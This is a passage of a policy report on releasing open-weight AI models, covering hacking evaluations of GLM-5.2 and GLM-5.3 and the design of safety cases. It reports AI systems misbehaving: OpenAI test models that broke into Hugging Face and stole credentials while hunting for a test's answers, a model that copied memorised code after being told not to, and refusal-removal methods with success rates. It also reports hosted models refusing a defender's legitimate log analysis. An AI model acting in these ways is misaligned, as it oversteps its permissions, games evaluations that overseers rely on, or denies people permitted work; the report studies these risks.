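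A developer can also compare publishing the weights with offering the same model only as a hosted service, which isolates the effect of publication. This may give a much higher marginal risk than a comparison with other open-weight models, because it counts in full the loss of monitoring, account bans and later fixes.

Test scores also don't measure changes in price. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on short hacking tasks as the closed model Claude Opus 4.5. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, tasks that both models solved every time cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A release can therefore add risk without raising the highest score, because attackers with smaller budgets can afford the same capability.

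### When every developer reasons alike

Developers often also have reason to think their own release matters little because a competitor will soon publish something similar. Suppose five developers each have a model that scores 71, and each has an 80 percent chance of holding it back. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Each can correctly predict that at least one of the five will probably publish, and may conclude that holding back would achieve nothing.

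In practice, the five developers' decisions are linked. They read the same research, use similar tests and compare their models with the same rivals, so an argument that persuades one will probably persuade the others. Each should therefore consider what would happen if every developer in its position published, as well as what its own release would add. If the releases together would make an unacceptable capability public, the low marginal risk of each one does not justify the policy they share. A binding rule would help, because a developer that held back would know its competitors had to do the same.

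Releasing a model first creates marginal risk even when a competitor is certain to release a similar one later. A developer that publishes four months before anyone else would have gives attackers four more months with the capability and defenders four fewer months to prepare for it. A comparison of scores would not show this risk.

Absolute risk sets a limit that does not depend on what competitors have done, but a rule based on it alone would also give poor results. Once a model that scores 71 is public, blocking a similar one that costs as much to run would deprive people of useful software while barely reducing what attackers can do. A sensible rule would consider both absolute risk and the risk a release adds. A developer could publish a model above the limit only if another such model were already public and the new one added almost nothing to what attackers could already do, counting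 price and ease of use.

Someone still has to decide how much added risk is acceptable. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety instead of ideology or commercial pressure. That requires a published threshold, and OpenAI did not share the ones it used for gpt-oss.

### How close open models are to the frontier

As open-weight models approach the best closed ones, the gap between them provides less protection. In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, tested it on hacking and biology tasks and judged that it trailed two closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, by just a few months, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks,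 while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking tests on it.

Opus 4.7's refusals make SaferAI's hacking comparison with it incomplete, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. They also show why models with similar capabilities can pose different risks. Someone who wanted help with those hacking tasks could get it immediately from GLM-5.2, but would have had to get past the safeguards of Opus 4.7.

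Other evaluators reached similar estimates of the gap:

| Evaluator | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Hacking and biology | GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 level with models released 4 months earlier |
| AISI | Simulated attacks on whole networks | GLM-5.2 level with a model released just under 7 months earlier |
| Epoch AI | General capability | Best open-weight models 4 months behind on average since January 2026 |

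AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking ability has narrowed. The institute made no special effort to bring out the models' full abilities, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Safeguards hardly hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers tried again. The general estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index and is weak evidence about any particular danger.

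Long attacks were still difficult for GLM-5.2. It stalled partway through a 32-step attack on one of AISI's simulated networks, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on short technical tasks, including three that required multi-stage exploits, but no success on its long attack scenarios. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not keep a long plan going. If planning is the obstacle, better software around the model might remove it without any change to the weights.

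CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. It added that users running the model themselves could get around its safeguards anyway.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

These estimates cover only the risks. Supporters of open weights argue that publishing capable models also makes people safer, and more than 70 companies made that case in the open letter of 24 July 2026, hosted by Microsoft. The signatories reason that attackers will use advanced AI regardless, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They expect teams to find and fix more flaws when many of them can examine the same models. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since these can be breached or can fail in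 ways outsiders cannot detect.

The signatories were responding to a political threat as well as a technical question. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to head off a US government ban or limit on open weights, and thinks this worry is reasonable after what happened to Claude Fable 5. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), published two days before the letter, describes both companies warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI nevertheless signed the letter over the following weekend, as did Google, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The two positions partly overlap, because the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they urge policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models as well as an outright ban.

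Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He rejected a ban, arguing that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because legitimate American businesses are not the likely misusers. He accepted much of the letter's economic case but rejected the assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

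Amodei wants mandatory tests of open and closed models for hacking, biological and alignment risks, with less capable models exempt. The tests would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part. He thinks it might, since AI-assisted biological weapons would threaten China too. The Next Web notes that the White House's voluntary review covers some closed models for hacking risk but reportedly no open ones so far.

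Both sides have money at stake, which is a reason to check their claims against actual cases. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit from stricter scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or software that become more valuable when good models are free.

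### The break-in at Hugging Face

One such case came in July 2026, just before the letter. An autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the breach.

The security team needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruder had done. They first sent it to leading closed models, which CBS News names as Claude Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own hardware and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. No stolen credentials or attack data left the company's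 systems.

The intruder turned out to be a group of models that OpenAI was testing. They were looking for the answers to a hacking test, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face did not know the intruder's identity when it published its account on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

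The incident is good evidence that open weights can help defenders. A capable model was available immediately and without approval, and it worked on material that hosted models refused to process. The incident is weaker evidence for releasing increasingly dangerous models, because GLM-5.2 had to read and organise a long log, which does not obviously require the ability to build new attacks. A provider could also have vetted Hugging Face, a well-known company, in advance and given it a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does for selected partners. That would have got the log analysed too, but Hugging Face would have had to send its sensitive data to the provider.

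Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised having a capable model tested and ready on one's own machines before an attack. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, went further and said that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own.

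### When open access favours defence

Papadatos's hospital example shows why patching speed matters. Defenders who find a flaw still have to write, test and install a fix, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Suppose a hospital could start searching for flaws with the best closed model on the day it came out, and needed six months to find and fix those the model could exploit. If an equally capable open-weight model appeared ten months after the closed one, the hospital would be ready four months early. If it appeared after seven months, the hospital would be ready one month early. If it appeared after four, the hospital would be exposed for two months.

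The gap between closed and open release helps only if defenders can use the closed model during it. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is Anthropic's account of its own programme, and the flaws still have to be fixed once found, but it is a substantial head start. Releasing the weights later could then extend the benefit to everyone the company had not selected. For a model that is very good at hacking, releasing it to vetted defenders first and to the public later therefore seems better for defence than publishing the weights immediately.

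Defenders do have some lasting advantages. They can read their own source code and logs, which attackers often cannot, and AI makes it practical to examine all of it. One repair to a widely used program can protect millions of people. But Kapoor and colleagues note that defenders have to guard against every flaw, while an attacker needs only one that works. Open access should help defence most where maintainers of shared software use the models and their users' software updates automatically. It will help less with old hospital equipment or industrial machinery that is hard to update.

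Cost also affects who benefits. Large companies can usually pay for closed models or get vetted access, so open weights add most for small firms, volunteer programmers and organisations in countries that closed providers do not serve. Many of these cannot run a model like GLM-5.2, which has about 750 billion parameters, and readers commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a much smaller one would do. Organisations with little hardware could rent the larger model from a hosting company, but they would lose the privacy that Hugging Face valued. Criminals face the same hardware costs, but they can spend their whole budget on one promising target and recover it from the proceeds. Cheaper models therefore help both attackers and defenders, and the side with more staff ready to act on the results gains more.

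Defence is much slower in biology. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, to argue that defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case. People cannot install a vaccine like a software update, and early access to a model does not let scientists prepare for every virus an attacker might choose.

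In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues argued for less concern, citing two studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to information for biological attacks compared with the internet. They also suggested that information might not be the main obstacle. Models have improved a great deal since, and in AISI's later study they helped non-experts plan how to recover a virus. An attacker still has to do the laboratory work, and screening orders for synthetic DNA provides another chance to intervene, but neither obstacle depends on making the weights public.

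Biological defenders are also easier to identify than software defenders. Millions of people maintain computers, and no company could vet them all, whereas vaccine developers and high-security laboratories are relatively few and already regulated. An AI developer could give them controlled access to a dangerous biology model and keep most of the defensive benefit of open release. The defensive case for open release is therefore reasonably strong for software, if fixes arrive in time, but weak for the knowledge needed to make a pandemic weapon.

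Amodei says rigorous testing before release should settle such questions, but testing can answer only part of them. It can show whether a model can find software flaws or help make a virus, but not how quickly hospitals install updates or how many DNA suppliers screen their orders. So a developer who claims that its release will help defenders also needs evidence about the defenders.

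## What happened when GLM-5.3 was released?

The release of GLM-5.3 is the closest thing so far to a real test of these arguments on a model near the frontier. Z.ai launched it on 14 August 2026 as the successor to GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face had used to analyse its break-in. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai warned GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai then published the weights, and altered copies appeared within days.

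### Two weeks before the weights

Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, present the release as an example of staged access. They say vetted security partners evaluated the model first, Z.ai then offered wider hosted access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Their source is a statement that Z.ai posted on launch day, so it is evidence only of what the company planned.

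The first two stages seem to have overlapped. SiliconANGLE reported at launch that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could already use GLM-5.3. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Z.ai reserved sensitive exploit features for the vetted partners.

The two weeks in which Z.ai still controlled the model were too short for outside evaluators to finish their work. For GLM-5.2, CAISI had completed its assessment 22 days after release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, nearly five weeks after launch, and Anthropic published its own on 29 September. The weights were public by then, so no finding could have stopped the release.

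Z.ai also announced on launch day, before it had the results, that the weights would follow in roughly two weeks, and they did. When OpenAI delayed gpt-oss, it left the new release date open.

Much of the testing that Z.ai has described measured the model's abilities rather than the strength of its safeguards. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the company used the model to look for flaws in real software, working with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security firms, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives scores on three hacking benchmarks and explains how the company ran them. It does not include refusal rates or scores for a version without refusals, and it does not specify any result that would have led Z.ai to withhold the weights. Z.ai may have run such tests privately, but readers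 of the card cannot tell what the two weeks of work on safeguards changed.

Z.ai had reason to check GLM-5.3's safeguards, because CAISI had found in July that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. In October, Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on offensive hacking tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

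### A better attacker from the same base model

GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share a base model, so all of GLM-5.3's improvement came from later training. Axios reports that this training included practice on hacking tasks in controlled environments. With a six-hour limit, GLM-5.2 solved 39 of the 869 attack-development tasks in ExploitGym, and GLM-5.3 solved 130. According to the model card, hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

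The improvement also bears on whether GLM-5.2 was safe to release, because another well-resourced group could have tried similar training on its public weights. Z.ai published those weights on 16 June, and less than two months later it had a model built on the same base that was much better at hacking. Few groups have Z.ai's staff, practice tasks and computing power, although SiliconANGLE notes that the company built its training system on open-source tools. CAISI's July tests found GLM-5.2 as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, but they could not measure what more training would add.

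Z.ai's scores also show how much an estimate of marginal risk depends on the choice of test. CyberGym measures whether a model can find flaws and confirm that they are real. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on it, only 1.2 points more than DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best rival open-weight model on the card. On ExploitGym, however, GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks, nearly twice Kimi K3's 70. A developer who reported only the CyberGym score could have called the added risk immaterial.

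### How close it came to the frontier

Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which their company had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. Vonk (2026), a blogger who usually recommends running models on one's own machine, presents their figures alongside CAISI's in *Open weights, no brakes*. The table adds Irregular's results and Z.ai's reported scores. The comparison to Mythos 5 comes from a Reuters article by Baptista and Chen.

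| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | ExploitBench | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Average score, with partial credit |
| CAISI | ExploitBench | 61.1% | Best US score: 100% | Best of three attempts, with partial credit |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 (14%) | Complete exploits only |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best US score: 44.4% | Best of three attempts |
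| Anthropic | 100 tasks on open-source software | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% | Full control over what the program does next |
| Irregular | 13 multi-stage attacks | 3 completed | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a similar test | At least one success |

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The three testers' scores range from 12 to 61 percent, mainly because the testers count partial exploits differently. Z.ai and CAISI give credit when a model gets most of the way to an exploit, but Anthropic does not. Anthropic's count is closer to what a novice could use, while a skilled attacker might be able to finish a partial exploit by hand.

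CAISI estimates that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind the best US models. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding of a near-tie between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, because Mythos Preview dates from April and GLM-5.3 roughly matched it in August.

Anthropic's results are too close to rank the two models. The gap on ExploitBench is 1.5 percentage points, and the margin of error would be about 4.6 points if all the attempts were independent. The true margin is probably wider, because the benchmark has only 41 tasks and the models attempted them repeatedly.

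The second test's result is based on four successes against six. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on it, as did Kimi K3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Anthropic concludes that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold. But the jump may be less abrupt than it looks, because a model that could solve 2 percent of such tasks would still score zero on 100 of them about 13 percent of the time.

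An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the company's researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in the software of network devices. These findings are better evidence of practical danger than a benchmark score, but skilled researchers chose the targets, and the attacks ran in isolated test environments.

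GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor to Anthropic's models, and Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public when it published the analysis. But other testers support the analysis's main finding. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, and Irregular recorded its strongest result from an open model. Irregular also works for OpenAI, so it is not wholly disinterested. Z.ai did not immediately respond when The Straits Times asked for comment.

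In separate tests, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory after the testers had told it not to. This makes the model's scores harder to trust, because a benchmark that checks only the final answer would count these as successes.

### How the refusals came off

GLM-5.3 refuses when someone openly asks it to attack a critical system. Anthropic tested three ways to bypass these refusals in a simulated setting, 50 times each. A deceptive prompt succeeded 64 percent of the time, a method that requires control over how the model runs succeeded 92 percent, and an abliterated copy, modified to suppress refusals, complied every time.

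None of these methods worked on Claude, but only its resistance to the deceptive prompt is evidence of better refusal training. Claude's users can't use the other two methods, because Anthropic controls the service and keeps the weights private.

Abliterating GLM-5.3 cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing, and it estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Both sums are far more than the few dollars it took to remove the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but neither would stop an organised criminal group. Vonk reports that the edited model refused between 2 and 12 percent of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90 percent. Tom's Hardware reports refusal rates of 6 percent for GLM-5.3 and 14 percent for GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version.

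The edited model did no worse than the original on science questions, which weakens the hope that models this large can't be edited without harming their capabilities. But science questions don't reliably predict performance on long hacking tasks. An attacker may not need the edited model for those anyway, since the original refused none of Irregular's tasks.

Anthropic describes GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards", while Z.ai says it spent two weeks strengthening them. Vonk points out that both can be true, because people could remove whatever refusals Z.ai had added.

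### Control after release

By 8 September, Abliteration AI was selling access to an altered version of GLM-5.3 that it hosts. *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that the company advertises the model for offensive security work, red-teaming and testing AI agents, and does not offer the altered weights for download. The company could therefore still vet its customers.

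Z.ai kept a little influence through its licence. According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*, companies that host the model for others and have revenue above a set level need a security review by Z.ai. This requirement may restrain large, law-abiding hosts but not criminals.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. People had already been using it on hosting platforms under the name Ox Alpha, without knowing who had made it. In Anthropic's tests, Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. A staged release of the larger model achieves less if a smaller model with some of the same abilities is released on looser terms.

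Running the full GLM-5.3 model still takes data-centre hardware, but attackers need only enough money to rent it. Vonk compares this barrier with the one around Mythos Preview, which attackers could get only by passing Anthropic's vetting.

### What defenders got

Z.ai and its partners used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, and they rated 1,097 of them as medium or high severity. The count is the company's own, though experts reviewed the findings and removed duplicates. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a reprint of a Wired article, reports that Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for weaknesses. These efforts benefit defenders, but Z.ai could have provided the same benefits while keeping the weights private. Publishing the weights also let defenders search confidential code without sending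 it to anyone.

The timing of the release worked against some of that benefit. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai had publicly disclosed only 53 of the flaws by launch day and was keeping the rest secret while it notified the affected projects. That left about 2,380 undisclosed two weeks before Z.ai planned to publish the weights. Maintainers may already have fixed some of them, but anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could run it on the same public code and would probably find some of the same flaws.

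Z.ai in effect gave these projects about two weeks to repair their flaws, rather than the customary few months, before it released a tool that could rediscover them. It could have tied the release to repairs, for example by waiting until maintainers had fixed most of the serious flaws. That would have helped defenders more than two extra weeks of work on refusals that anyone could remove.

It is much harder to find out how attackers have used the model. Anthropic and Irregular measured what GLM-5.3 can do by running attacks in sandboxes and simulations, so their results don't show how criminals have used it. The model's Hugging Face page shows about 410,000 downloads in a month, but not what people did with the model. Investigators usually can't tell from a finished exploit which model wrote it, so they would probably have to find the model on a suspect's computer or get records from a company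 that hosted it.

Repairs are easier to follow because Z.ai keeps a public ledger of the flaws it found and whether it has disclosed them. Outsiders can compare the disclosure dates with the dates of the fixes and the weights' release.

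## What would a credible safety case for open weights contain?

When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, outsiders could not tell what test result would have kept the weights private. The same was true when OpenAI released gpt-oss a year earlier. A safety case is meant to make this clear. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it lets readers follow the reasoning from the test results to the decision.

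### How a safety case works

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the claim the developer wants to establish, for example that the risk of a mass-casualty event stays below a certain level. The argument is the reasoning for that claim, the evidence supports each step, and the scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. The developer usually writes the case before a major decision, an independent reviewer checks it, and it then goes to the decision-maker. The system counts as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

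Safety cases come from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies once showed that a system was safe by following fixed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not make companies examine how their own systems might fail. Safety cases are now common in nuclear power and aviation. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of how well they work, although most practitioners think they are effective. Critics warn that safety cases can give false assurance, because a good one is hard to write and check.

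AI companies have only begun to use safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI had introduced them by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Both documents focus on models that OpenAI trains and runs on its own systems, where it can still intervene.

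A good case also lists the ways it could be wrong. Testing cannot prove safety as a mathematician proves a theorem, so *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats the reader's degree of confidence as something to work out explicitly, including when some risk has to remain. OpenAI did not present its gpt-oss study as a safety case, but the biology part fits the format:

| Part | gpt-oss and biological weapons |
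|---|---|
| Claim | Publishing the weights would not give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat |
| Scope | An expert attacker with a seven-figure computing budget who cannot train such a model from scratch |
| Argument | Even after malicious fine-tuning, the model stays below the "High" danger level |
| Evidence | Scores below o3 on most biology tests, and below human experts on correcting laboratory procedures |
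| Ways it could be wrong | Small training sets, harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, better methods invented later |

The hole in the argument is the unpublished threshold for "High".

### Four arguments for release

*Safety Cases* (2024), an early attempt to adapt the method to AI, describes several kinds of argument. Developers can argue that the system cannot cause the harm (inability), that restrictions around the system prevent the harm (control), or that the system could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended (trustworthiness). The paper predicts that developers will rely mostly on inability arguments at first, then on control, and later on trustworthiness.

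A company that hosts its model can follow that path as the model becomes more capable, but a developer who publishes the weights gives up the control this requires. Open-weight developers therefore rely for longer on the argument that the model is incapable of causing serious harm, and support it with claims that the release adds little risk, that the safeguards will last, or that society can absorb the harm.

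**The model cannot do the harm, even after people try to make it dangerous.** This argument can be enough on its own. If a well-funded team has tried hard to make the model dangerous and it still falls well short of being able to do the harm, it doesn't matter how easily people remove its refusals or what other developers publish. The argument depends on how thorough that attempt was, and developers can no longer use it once a model can do the harm.

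**The release adds little risk.** The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus, as of January 2025, that the risks of openness should be judged by how much risk a release adds. But many small additions can together exceed any limit, so this argument also needs an absolute limit on total risk. It comes closest to being sufficient by itself when an equally capable and equally cheap model is already public.

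**The safeguards will last.** No developer can rely on this argument alone today. Researchers tampered with 21 open-weight models and concluded that current defences don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a public model stays safe, according to the University of Waterloo. Filtering the training data makes an attacker's work harder, but the worst-case tests should already reflect that benefit as a lower score after testers have tried to teach the missing knowledge back. A durable safeguard is therefore best treated as a reason the model lacks a dangerous capability, because counting it again as a separate argument would overstate the case.

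**Society can absorb the harm.** In principle, this argument could be a sufficient safety case by itself. For example, a model that can exploit only software flaws that everyone has already patched is harmless, however skilled it is. In practice, the developer needs evidence about hospitals, software maintainers and DNA suppliers, which it doesn't control. The argument is more useful for deciding how much capability is tolerable than as a complete safety case, and it is weak for pandemic weapons.

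Combining two imperfect arguments helps less than it seems because the same mistake can undermine both. Suppose the inability argument has a 10 percent chance of being wrong and the resilience argument has a 20 percent chance. If the errors were independent, the chance of both being wrong would be only 2 percent. But if testers underestimate the model, defenders will also have prepared for a weaker one. If that mistake accounts for 8 of the inability argument's 10 percentage points, the chance of both being wrong is at least 8 percent.

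### What a sufficient case would include

A case that could justify an irreversible release needs seven parts:

1. **Named harms and limits fixed in advance.** The developer specifies each harm, the attacker and the test result that would be too dangerous, and publishes all three before testing.
2. **Worst-case variants.** Testers measure a helpful-only variant and maliciously fine-tuned versions, with a browser and good tools.
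3. **A stated elicitation budget.** The case gives the money, computing power, staff and time that testers used, and shows how the scores changed as spending rose. If a score was still climbing when the money ran out, the true worst case is probably higher.
4. **A margin for later improvement.** In an illustrative case, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of better prompting and scaffolds, and for further training with over 10 percent of the original computing power. Once progress exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. A new case cannot recall published weights, so their margin has to cover the whole period in which attackers might find the model useful.
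5. **Cumulative risk.** The developer compares the model with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest release, so that small increases cannot add up unnoticed.
6. **Independent testers with the full weights.** They choose their own attacks and can publish what they find.
7. **Conditions that stop the release.** The case states which findings would halt it and who has the authority to do so, even after the company has announced a date.

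Current practice falls far short of this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) proposes four criteria for evaluating open-weight models and checks 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has trained a 200-billion-parameter model that is good at programming, and filtered text about dangerous pathogens out of its training data. All the figures that follow are invented. The developer assumes an attacker with $5 million who cannot train a comparable model from scratch. Before testing, it publishes two limits that it set with outside experts:

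- **Biology.** The test has 400 questions on planning and correcting laboratory work, and human experts average 60 percent. The panel judges that a model scoring below 50 percent would leave a group of novices still needing a specialist, so the limit is 50 percent.
- **Hacking.** The test has 100 tasks, each of which requires a working attack on up-to-date, widely used software. The limit is 20 percent.

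The developer also sets a fixed baseline using the best open-weight model without refusals from two years earlier, which scored 26 percent on the biology test and 6 percent on the hacking test. The developer allows total rises of 10 and 8 percentage points from that baseline, so the ceilings are 36 percent for biology and 14 percent for hacking.

| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Model as released | 3% | 9% |
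| Helpful-only variant | 22% | 11% |
| After the developer's malicious fine-tuning | 30% | 14% |
| Best result by outside testers | 33% | 16% |
| Allowance for measurement error | 5 points | 7 points |
| Allowance for later improvement | 8 points | 10 points |
| **Adjusted worst case** | **46%** | **33%** |
| Limit on the adjusted worst case | 50% | 20% |
| Ceiling on the best measured result | 36% | 14% |

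The allowance for measurement error is the usual 95 percent margin for a score *p* on *n* questions:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For hacking, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.84/100), or about 7 points. To estimate how much the new model might improve after release, the developer retested its previous open-weight model two years after its release, using the newest tools and the best versions that outsiders had made. Its scores had risen by 8 points in biology and 10 in hacking. The developer assumes that the new model will improve by about as much, mostly in the first two years, which is one of the weaker assumptions in the case.

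The biology argument passes. An outside team spent $400,000 on specialist data to teach the model what the filter had removed, but the model scored only 33 percent. The adjusted score is 4 points below the limit, so the safety case should include a warning that a slightly larger allowance would reverse the result.

The hacking argument fails because the worst case, with the two allowances, is 33 percent, which is above the 20 percent limit. No tester got above 16 percent, so a developer who ignored the allowances would have published the weights. The claim that the release adds little also fails. The new model's 16 percent is above the ceiling of 14 percent. The best open-weight model already available scores 10 percent without refusals, so the new one would let attackers complete 60 percent more tasks.

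That leaves the argument that society can absorb the harm. Suppose the developer keeps the weights private and gives vetted defenders hosted access. The defenders find 1,000 serious flaws, and maintainers fix half of them within 90 days. If the number of unfixed flaws keeps halving at that rate, fixing 90 percent will take 90 × log₂(10), or about 299 days.

The developer therefore withholds the weights and sets a condition for reconsidering. Once maintainers have fixed 90 percent of the flaws, outside testers will run the stripped model on 100 new tasks drawn from the updated software, along with the older models to keep the baseline comparable. If the new model scores 4 percent, its adjusted worst case is 4 + 4 + 10 = 18 percent, which is within the limit. At 6 percent, it would be 6 + 5 + 10 = 21 percent, and the weights would stay private.

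### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 is the most detailed attempt so far to set such rules for open weights. Tse and colleagues base the release decision on four dimensions: deployment environment, threat source, enabling capability (what a capable attacker could get out of the weights) and societal resilience. The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk society can tolerate. A model crosses the threshold when its risk exceeds that tolerance, so the same model could be too dangerous to release this year and acceptable later.

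Tse and colleagues argue that thresholds should be lower for open weights than for hosted models. A host can reduce risk with filters and account checks, and can turn some attackers away. Publishing the weights gives the model to every kind of attacker, for use in any setting. A developer might therefore reasonably host a model that scores 60 on a dangerous-capability test but refuse to publish the weights of one that scores 50. The framework allows thresholds to rise if the open-source community gets better at finding and countering threats.

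The result places a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publishes the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra precautions | Restricts or stages access, for example through vetted researchers or a hosted service |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release |

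The green zone closely matches the worst-case standard. The yellow zone is less clear, because most of the precautions that make a yellow model tolerable disappear when its weights become public. A staged release should therefore end in public weights only if new evidence shows that the model belongs in the green zone. Tse and colleagues don't say which zone GLM-5.3 was in, or what changed during the two weeks before Z.ai published the weights.

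The framework also ties the amount of testing to how a model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and a third-party audit, while one well below them needs only lighter checks. This saves effort on weak models, but the best closed models keep improving. An open-weight model that could build the same attacks as Mythos Preview would have been at the frontier in April 2026 and might be well below it in 2028, even though unpatched hospitals could be just as vulnerable to it then. A fixed capability level would be a better trigger for thorough testing.

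### Thinking Machines Lab's staged path

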